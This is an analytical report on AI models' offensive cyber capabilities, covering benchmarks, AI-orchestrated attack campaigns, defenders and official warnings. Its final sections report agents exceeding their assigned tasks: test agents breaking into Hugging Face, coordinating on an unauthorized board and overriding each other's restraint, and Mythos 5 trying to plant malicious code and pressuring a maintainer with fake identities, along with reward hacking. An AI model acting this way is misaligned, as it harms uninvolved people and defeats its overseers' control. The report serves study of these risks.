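On AISI's ranges, raising the token budget from 10 to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 percent. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 9.8 steps to about 16. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Further gains therefore get increasingly expensive, but AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at only about $85. Raising the budget takes no particular technical skill. AISI found no plateau and expects further gains beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which benefit most from large budgets.

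A larger budget helps only if the agent can use it. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, tested ten models on ten easy-to-moderate CTF machines. Full solutions were rare, so their benchmark, DeepRed, gives partial credit. The team divided a published solution for each machine into checkpoints, such as recovering a password, and counted how many each agent reached within 60 actions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, averaging 35 percent, and no other model exceeded 22 percent.

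The agents knew the usual tools and could run them. They made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed or started over. They rarely saved intermediate results, although the machine kept its files throughout the attempt. Others broke in as an ordinary user and then looked for the flag without first gaining the administrator rights they needed.

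The models did better on familiar attack sequences, and a whole attack can be hard even when each step is simple. The machine with the highest average score followed a common attack pattern, and the models reached 24.6 percent of its checkpoints. They reached 12.9 percent on a machine where one stage used ROT13, a beginner's code.

Models that used more tokens in DeepRed didn't necessarily perform better. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2 Flash used 58.1 million tokens per machine, against 31.9 million for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, but reached only 20 percent of the checkpoints. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because AISI gave the same model different budgets, while DeepRed compared different models.

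DeepRed is a poor guide to the best models of 2026. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, which ruled out several of the strongest. The scores also depend on automated judging, in which one language model summarized each attempt and another awarded the checkpoints. The best pair of models agreed well with human raters, but with one summarizer, agreement was worse than chance whichever model judged. The behaviour the raters saw is probably more informative than the exact percentages. It resembles GPT-4's repeated mistakes in 2023, while the newest models can keep making progress for hours.

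### Why length and detection matter

Even a small chance of failure at each step can make a long attack likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that every step is independent and equally hard. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 32 steps in a row with probability 0.95³², or about 19 percent. If it can retry each failed step once without penalty, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all 32 steps then rises to about 92 percent.

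By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement in reliability per step can look like a sudden leap in completed attacks. A model that finishes 3 of 10 attacks succeeds at 96.3 percent of steps, counting those where it recovers from a mistake, while one that finishes 6 of 10 succeeds at 98.4 percent. On these assumptions, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint would have needed to cut its failures per step by only slightly more than half to double its completed attacks.

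In a defended network, any action can expose the attacker. Suppose every action has a 1 percent chance of detection. An attack that takes 300 actions goes unnoticed with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An attack that takes only 150 actions has a 22 percent chance of going unnoticed. Cutting the risk per action to 0.1 percent helps far more, giving a 300-action attack a 74 percent chance. Trial and error, which works well in a test environment without defenders, adds actions and so increases the risk of detection.

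Real attacks can be harder or easier than these assumptions imply. If an agent fails a step because it lacks the necessary skill, a retry will probably fail too. A first alert may lead defenders to watch more closely, which makes later detection more likely. But an alert helps defenders only if a person or program responds in time.

In AISI's first two ranges, the agent began with access to the network. Nobody was defending the machines, there was little or no defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the tests could not show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

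Language models may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other attack skills. In Irregular's shorter tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100 percent success rate at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion it scored 52 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. This is one company's comparison of two models, so it is only weak evidence of a wider pattern.

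### Adding defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compares the same attacks with and without AI defenders. Without them, an attacking agent captured every flag on two simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines. Against the most effective arrangement of defending agents, it captured none. In a military exercise with 16 machines, the number it took over fell from 16 to zero. In a simulated business network, defence slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

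The team summarizes these results as a fall in attacker success from 41–100 percent to 0–55 percent. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the 41 percent is an average across eight networks, while the defended cases described above started from complete or nearly complete takeovers. The individual comparisons are more useful and show a large effect.

The results don't show which part of the defence produced the benefit. The defending agents could make the machines' settings more secure as well as watch for intruders, and on the two flag-based networks they finished their first round of changes within 15 minutes. Much of the benefit may have come from closing obvious weaknesses, which an organization could do before any attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defenders to gain as much as attackers when models improve, but their experiment can't test that prediction because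 it compares conditions at a single point in time. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents.

The quality of the defending model mattered more on some networks than on others. The company's small model, alias2-mini, matched Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender on the flag-based networks. On the business network, it detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus but failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

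### A hardened network

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models took control of the research systems in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly finished the older corporate range, failed every time.

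*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were 78 percent, the chance of 12 straight successes would be about 5 percent. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical run took much longer than the five hours in the first headline. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solve.

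The agents received only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. DeepRed's agents had lost track of what they were doing after 20 actions. It is unclear how much of the difference came from training and how much from scaffolding, but the need for sustained work on an unfamiliar problem no longer reliably stops the best models.

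The network was still easier to attack than a well-run real one. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no person or AI responded to intrusions. One of Windows's standard protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which AISI had not intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

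Zorz also notes that the network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, unlike most organizations' networks today. Some of these differences may have made it harder to attack, because old, neglected machines and careless users give a real intruder openings that a clean simulation lacks. AISI did not test the models with a human expert guiding them, and they might achieve considerably more that way.

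These results are consistent with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target, because "hardened" covers a wide range of conditions and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a cautious organization would use. Turning on standard protections also removed most of the successes on ExploitGym. Defences still matter, but the next generation of models got past the level of defence that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol.

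### Professional penetration testing

Even a realistic range has a defined goal, whereas a company that hires penetration testers usually wants to know everything that is wrong. Include Security, which does this work, describes it as searching a vast system for the many parts that are broken in a way that affects security. A CTF has a designed path that ends at the flag, but a penetration tester has no equivalent sign that the search is finished.

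A client's software can also be much larger than a CTF puzzle, running to millions of lines where a puzzle may consist of a single program or a 200-line encryption scheme. The tester often can't run the software locally or see everything it depends on. The tester must also work out whether each apparent flaw is real, judge its severity and explain to the client why it matters, whereas a CTF player only has to find the flag and can choose whether to write a report.

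Include Security concludes that going from automated CTFs to automated penetration testing is still a big jump. The company sells human expertise, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the differences it lists are real. It also observes that successful vulnerability searches by language models often make the work resemble a CTF by narrowing the search to a small area and using earlier flaws as examples. If people can divide more of a tester's work in this way, the gap will shrink even if the models stay the same.

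Some results from real systems suggest that the gap is already smaller than the list implies. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a team of agents that outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network of 8,000 machines. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI quotes this estimate in its review of the public evidence on Mythos, but the estimate is the company's own and does not come from a controlled comparison.

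The same review shows how hard it is to measure skill outside a benchmark. Across 21 notable organizations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could more searching, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Some small open-weight models could also recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This only partly weakens Anthropic's claims, because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

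Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because experts had audited its code heavily and several AI tools had already searched it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems the earlier tools could not. In Epoch AI's view, previous models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging how serious they are and raising fewer false alarms. Both save human testers time. Its skill at building exploits probably helps, because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

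## What autonomous execution adds for attackers

Some of the limits that keep models from replacing professional penetration testers matter less to attackers. A tester has to look for everything wrong with a client's systems, but an attacker needs only one way in, and a criminal can often move on to another victim if the first is well protected. Whether the model can do the work itself matters more, because a person who receives only advice still has to carry it out.

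### From advice to action

Using an exploit that a language model suggests takes skill, and the beginners who most need the advice are the least able to tell when it is wrong. An agent that runs the exploit itself can use the target's response to correct its mistakes, even if the operator doesn't understand them. The operator still needs some skill to set up the agent, choose targets and use whatever it steals.

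Automation also reduces the labour each target takes. If agents do a share *a* of the work and people do the rest, the same team can handle

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as many targets. Automating 80 percent of the work allows 5 times as many, 90 percent allows 10 times and 99 percent allows 100 times. So the last few percent can matter more for the scale of attacks than the first eighty. With full automation, the limits are the running cost per success and the supply of vulnerable targets.

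An attacker with many targets can also tolerate a low success rate, even if each target allows only one attempt. With a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time, a criminal who doesn't care which company pays can try 5,000 companies once each and expect about 100 successes. The results wouldn't be independent, because a defence shared by most of the companies could stop nearly all of the attempts. Spies gain less from this approach because they usually want information from a particular organization, and a clumsy attempt may put it on guard.

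Speed matters because many defences depend on having time to react. A security team that needs eight hours to investigate an alert and shut an intruder out can interrupt an attack that takes three days, but not one that takes six hours. An agent can work through the night and reads output faster than a person, but it loses much of this advantage if it has to wait for someone to approve its next action.

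That wait also gives the attacker a chance to stop. A person who has to approve each attack might notice that the target is a hospital, or decide that the risk of arrest is too high. An attacker who automates the whole process decides only once, at the start, for every later victim. The attacker is still responsible for the results, unlike in cases where an agent does harm that no person directed.

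### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in which AI agents carried out most of the tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its safeguards did not prevent the campaign from starting, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organizations.

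Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. People chose the targets and controlled three later decisions: whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take and keep. Between these decisions, the agents worked mostly alone, often on several targets at once. They also kept detailed records, so a different operator could take over or resume the work after a break.

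In one example from the report, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If every operation took four hours and needed ten minutes of attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 at once.

The practical number was probably much lower, because the operators had to check the agents' findings. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic describes these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

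Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Software can filter out false claims about passwords by testing whether they work, much as it can check whether a flag matches. Deciding whether a document is secret, or worth having, takes knowledge of the victim and of what is already public. Espionage should therefore be harder to automate completely than a crime whose success a simple test can confirm.

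The strongest evidence of automation is the campaign's pace. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, sustaining several operations per second, which is faster than any human team could type. The claim that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work is harder to interpret, because such work has no natural unit. An agent may send hundreds of requests for a task an expert would finish with one, so counting requests would exaggerate its contribution. People also made the most consequential decisions.

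The group broke into a handful of 30 targets, but there is no comparison to show whether it would have done better or worse by hand. The agents may have helped mainly by letting the group pursue so many targets at once.

Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to run attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that, since Anthropic describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group built its own software to direct the agents. But most of its tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can obtain. If the coordinating software also became easy to obtain, a less capable group would have much less to build.

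### Google's findings in 2026

By the following autumn, such software was free to download. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by the company's threat intelligence group on November 16, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. In one case, Google found that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system developed exploits for flaws that software makers had just patched, then launched them. It used both leading commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines.

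Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or government. It inferred from Russian comments in their files that the attackers spoke Russian, but this is weak evidence because such comments are easy to fake.

Otto describes the attack as automated from end to end, without human involvement, but the words he quotes from Google cover only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A person still had to build the system and connect it to the models, and presumably had plans for the stolen data. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one comment called the system a pilot. The server held victims' data alongside more conventional attack scripts, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the system or the scripts obtained it. The case is good evidence that somebody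 built and used a system that needed no approval between finding a flaw and attacking it, but weaker evidence of how often the system succeeded.

This operator did without the human approvals that GTG-1002 had kept a year earlier. Better models are one possible reason, but the task was also different. An exploit against a website usually either works or fails, and an operator targeting a whole class of websites loses little when one attempt fails. A spy inside a government network has more reason to have a person check before the next step.

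Other cases involved more human direction. In September, Google described a suspected criminal who used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). The attacker had broken into an organization's cloud systems before starting the agents, so the six hours don't cover the whole attack. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to" (quoted in ITPro).

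Several groups have adopted penetration-testing agents that other people built and published openly. Otto lists an American aerospace organization and organizations across Asia among the targets. Markovic describes an FBI alert of November 13 about one such system, which attackers had used since at least August against organizations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. These cases support the claim that attackers need less skill better than the 2025 campaign does, because the attackers didn't have to build the agents themselves. But they don't show that beginners succeeded with them. The users included suspected Chinese espionage groups, one of which was also building its own automated system.

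So far, autonomous execution has changed the pace of attacks more than the methods. Google writes that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still relying on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. It also found that current agent systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra did far worse at evading detection than at attacking in Irregular's tests. Google expects both stealth and sophistication to improve.

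Many exploits written by AI are useless. After the makers of a popular web programming language patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably written by AI. Defenders lose time on such failures, and an attacker who gets only advice from a model has to sort through them by hand. An agent that can execute exploits can test them itself, so bad ones are less of an obstacle.

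### Official warnings

Governments had begun to warn about faster attacks before Google reported the French case. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The quoted sentence is about how quickly organizations need to revise their plans. AI-powered attacks had already happened by then, although the headline suggests they were still to come. Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 nine months earlier.

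In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale. When the agency launched the review in November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that the UK could see an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne thinks AI has not invented new kinds of attack but allows attackers to exploit weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for too long. In *Cyber chief*, a news release from the same month, the NCSC predicts AI-powered attacks on critical UK infrastructure within two years.

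The NCSC issued a further warning on December 1, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated research company, Zero Energy. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh writes that the progress of leading models changes the risk for every organization. The post calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The post also advises organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

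This evidence shows what models can do, but not whether criminals are doing it or how many more attacks to expect. Zero Energy had no security team, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A warning based on capability still makes sense, because replacing old systems can take years and attackers could adopt a new tool within weeks.

### The case for a smaller effect

Attackers may have little use for much of this skill. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), the security writer Adrian Sanabria points out that most criminals want easy money and do no more work than they must. Flaws that are years old already keep them "well fed", and stolen credentials often let them log in without any exploit. As of September 2026, Sanabria had seen little sign that attackers were commonly using AI to create exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the software's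 maker knows about them. He also hadn't seen a rise in the use of zero-days generally.

This is a good argument against expecting a sudden surge in new exploits, but a weaker one against expecting automation to help attackers, because criminals who rely on old flaws would also benefit from an agent that makes exploiting them less work. Sanabria accepts this and expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes able to do the whole job. He and Horne agree that old weaknesses are plentiful, but disagree about whether attackers were already exploiting about as many of them as they wanted to.

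How much autonomous execution adds for attackers depends on what limits them now. As an invented example, suppose a criminal group spends 40 percent of its time breaking into companies and 60 percent on other work, such as negotiating ransoms and moving money. If agents take over 90 percent of the break-in work, the group still has 64 percent of its original workload, so it can attack about 1.6 times as many companies. It could attack ten times as many if breaking in were its only work. Agents may take over some of the other work too. During the 2025 campaign, they sorted stolen data by its value.

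Sanabria adds that benchmark results usually omit the cost, and that a bill of tens of thousands of dollars might deter attackers. That objection has weakened since September. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy at a median cost of $168, although a criminal would also have to pay for failed attempts and either get past the model's safeguards or use an open-weight model. He also objects that benchmarks tend to leave out active defenders, and Zero Energy does too.

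It is also hard for outsiders to check what companies say about attacks. Anthropic names no victims and publishes none of the logs behind its estimate of 80 to 90 percent. It also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models, so its suggestion that the case reflects behaviour across leading models is an inference. In May 2026, Google concluded that AI had helped write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google's evidence was the style of the code, including unusually detailed comments and an invented severity rating. Such clues make AI involvement likely, but they can't show how much a person contributed, and an attacker can remove them.

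The companies also sell AI for defence. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces that the era of autonomous attacks has arrived and promotes Google's own security product on the same page. Anthropic ends its account of the campaign by urging security teams to try AI. These interests are a reason to be cautious about words like "first" and "unprecedented", but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks happened. Anthropic had to admit that a hostile group had used its product to break into other organizations, and it published the model's failures along with its successes.

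### What the incident data show

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities offer a partial test of these views. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

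Google attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers' rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". But its zero-day counts also rose, which complicates this explanation. Otto reports an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August. The rough monthly rates below assume that 11 is the average for January to July and that the totals include zero-days.

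| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 12.4 |
| Flaws already public | 2.6 | 5.3 |

On these assumptions, exploitation of public flaws doubled, while that of zero-days rose by about half. This fits Google's emphasis on public flaws, but zero-days started from a higher level and account for more than half of the additional cases. Their rise is also evidence against Sanabria's impression, two weeks before Google published its figures, that zero-day use had not risen. Much of the increase came in August, and one busy month could reflect a few campaigns that each used several flaws.

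The figures don't show that AI caused the rise. Researchers are using AI to find and report more vulnerabilities, which gives attackers more public flaws to choose from. Even if attackers had used no AI and exploited the same small fraction of these flaws as before, the number exploited would have grown. Better detection could also raise the count of zero-days.

A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because a flaw used against one company counts the same as a flaw used against thousands. This may explain why Google's figures rose while UK officials saw no matching wave of attacks. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, without a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Martin reported that experts still had not observed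 a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Data on timing would test the claim about speed more directly. Greig describes one flaw that a group of attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. An organization that installs patches once a month could easily have been too late. But human attackers have sometimes moved that fast too, so one case can't show a trend. A steady fall in the time between disclosure and first exploitation, across many flaws, would be much better evidence.

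If the claim about scale is right, each attacker should have more victims, but to tell whether automation was responsible, investigators would need to record how often they find signs of an agent. Horne's forecast is simpler to test. If attackers were short of labour, the number of incidents should rise sharply as agents take over more of the work. If the number stays level through 2027 while agents keep improving, Sanabria's account of what criminals need will look much stronger.

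## When an agent goes beyond its assigned task

In July 2026, agents taking security tests attacked a company and a software project that nobody had told them to attack. They did it to try to pass the tests.

### What a success check leaves out

A success check records whether an agent obtained the result, but usually not whether it had permission for its actions, kept to its assigned systems, or harmed anyone. Human contestants know these limits from the rules, the law and common sense, so competition organizers rarely build them into the scoring. An agent respects them only if its training or instructions lead it to.

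Suppose an agent working on a CTF puzzle can solve it as intended, stop and report failure, or get the flag improperly, for instance by taking it from a system outside the test. The table shows the maximum score for each choice when scoring depends only on getting the flag.

| Choice | Score if the puzzle has a solution | Score if the puzzle is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Solve it as intended | 1 | 0 |
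| Stop and report failure | 0 | 0 |
| Obtain the flag improperly | 1 | 1 |

If the puzzle is impossible, a model can score only by acting improperly, no matter how rarely that works or how much harm it does. The newsletter EHO Musings describes this as a clear success criterion with no satisfactory failure state. A test score normally doesn't change the model. But training with automatic checks reinforces whatever behavior passes, so a model that passed by improper means during training may try similar ones in a test.

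Changing the scores is difficult because credit for stopping can also discourage honest attempts at hard puzzles. Suppose a success earns 1 point, stopping earns 0.2, and the improper route works 10 percent of the time. On an impossible puzzle, stopping scores better on average than the improper route. But it also scores better than an honest attempt at a hard puzzle that the agent has a 15 percent chance of solving. Credit for stopping should therefore depend on whether the puzzle is impossible, which the tester often doesn't know.

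Another option is to deduct a point for each violation the tester detects and give no credit for the flag. An improper route that works 10 percent of the time then no longer raises the expected score once the tester catches about 9 percent of violations. If the route always works, the tester has to catch more than half. Undetected violations still earn full credit, so training with these penalties could also teach a model to avoid detection.

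*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found explicit reward hacking by two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat too often for its ability to be measured confidently. Most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding a published answer, and distort only the score.

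### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit known flaws to reach protected flags. While looking for solutions to the benchmark, the agents got past the limits OpenAI had set and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

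OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Although most of the agents were supposed to work alone, they exchanged information on an unauthorized message board. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 were on the board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to counts by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that investigated the incident with METR.

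The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert on July 19 led the company to the agents' activity, and it connected them to the attack the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI's models broke into four accounts on four publicly available services.

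Impossible or nearly impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Some of them may have been possible, but EHO Musings reports that METR concluded at least 30 percent of the exploits could not be built with the required vulnerability.

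OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that those using the most reasoning were mainly responsible for the incident. Some agents turned to riskier strategies as they put more effort into a task. Larger budgets help agents finish long attacks, but in this case they also gave agents more time to look for improper ways to complete the task.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag improperly. But they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended vulnerability, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores. Checking more strictly how an agent solved a task is no substitute for limiting what it may do, and here the expectation of a stricter check prolonged the attack.

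The agents also influenced one another. Agents sometimes showed real restraint, but another agent could easily override it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. Others refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics or acted to stop the transfer of private data.

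OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the environment became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the model's conduct in July. That caution is appropriate, because the rising rate doesn't show how often the model would have attacked Hugging Face without that training.

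METR (2026) took no payment for its investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. OpenAI's own account also includes facts that embarrass the company. One of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance.

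In response, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, it was still delaying its largest planned training run. It now requires that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders directly address the missing failure state, but they have to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones.

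### Mythos 5 in the UK test

UK AISI's incident happened later the same month, but its agents didn't have to escape from anything because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

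In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real harm, but it notes that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding.

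Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Sol took unsanctioned actions in 1 of its 35 runs. If the two models had been equally likely to take such actions, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten runs only about 2 percent of the time. This calculation assumes independent runs under equal conditions, but some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. This makes the evidence of a difference between the models weaker than the calculation implies.

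AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. Such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as people intend and respect the limits they set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to have no solution within the intended scope. That fits the pattern in ExploitGym. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the task did not have to seem impossible for this to happen.

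### Replaying the incident

During the test, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that mattered by resuming its run in a simulation from just before it submitted the malicious code. Before resuming it, they edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the internet was real.

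With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model should have drawn the same conclusion, although a 12 percent failure rate is high for a direct instruction.

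Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack despite stating that it would harm someone. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap, all of them from Anthropic. A model's answer to a question about harm is therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a long task, much as early models could often name a vulnerability that they could not exploit.

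Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often inferred this from signs that the maintainer used AI programming tools, which many real programmers also use. Sometimes it argued circularly that the target had to be part of the test because a proper test would never authorize an attack on an outsider. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they say this is difficult to establish.

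The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond one incident. In each, a model received a security challenge with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
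|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's priorities might well attack. Opus 4.8's measured rate may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in about three quarters of its runs.

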